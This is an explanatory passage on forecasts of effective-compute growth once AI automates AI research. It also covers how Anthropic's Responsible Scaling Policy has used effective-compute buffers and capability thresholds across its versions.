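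Informed forecasters still disagree widely. Redwood Research gives a median guess of 6 orders of magnitude of effective compute, all from better methods, in the first year after AI fully automates AI research. In Epoch AI's post, Ho puts the chance of 5 orders of magnitude in a year at about 15%. Redwood converts each order of magnitude into three times as many copies of an AI researcher, each running 1.25 times as fast and about 1.2 standard deviations more capable relative to human professionals. The capability figure is based partly on the exam scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so applying it to six further orders of magnitude, well beyond the best humans, is a long extrapolation. Redwood describes its post as speculative.

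### Effective compute in a company's safety rules

Anthropic has used similar calculations in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company handles catastrophic risks from its models. The first version, from September 2023, included a 6× scaling buffer meant to ensure that evaluations gave warning before a larger model became dangerous. If effective compute grew 13.5× a year, as in the worked example, it would use up a 6× buffer in about eight months.

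Growth would use up the 6× margin in about six months instead of eight if post-training multiplied the other growth by 3× a year, which is Anthropic's informal estimate. That estimate probably comes from an earlier version of the policy, because the Epoch AI post that reports it appeared a day after Anthropic had completely rewritten the policy in February 2026. A single large improvement is harder to allow for. InstructGPT's gain over GPT-3 was more than 130× by human preference and less than 3× on HellaSwag, so it would have far exceeded a 6× margin by human preference but not on HellaSwag.

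In practice, Anthropic could not establish the margin. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) reports that the evaluations in one domain were not designed to show a 6× buffer and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence, so it relied on observation and rough predictions. Version 2.1 of the policy, from March 2025, still used the idea in another way, setting a threshold for AI that could dramatically accelerate "the rate of effective scaling".

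The newer rules define that threshold by capabilities. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (effective July 8, 2026), models reach it if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly helped to double the rate of progress in aggregate capabilities. Anthropic would compare the new rate with the one it expected and with the fastest it had seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. Using at least three generations makes a one-time gain, such as the adoption of RLHF, less likely to distort the baseline.

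Effective compute remains only in a footnote, as an illustration of what doubling the pace of progress means. If compute and the efficiency of methods each grow threefold in a normal year, effective compute grows 9-fold, and making two years of progress in one year would require 81-fold growth. Anthropic adds that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve this. If compute still grew only threefold, methods would have to improve 27-fold in that year, three times the usual yearly gain in orders of magnitude.
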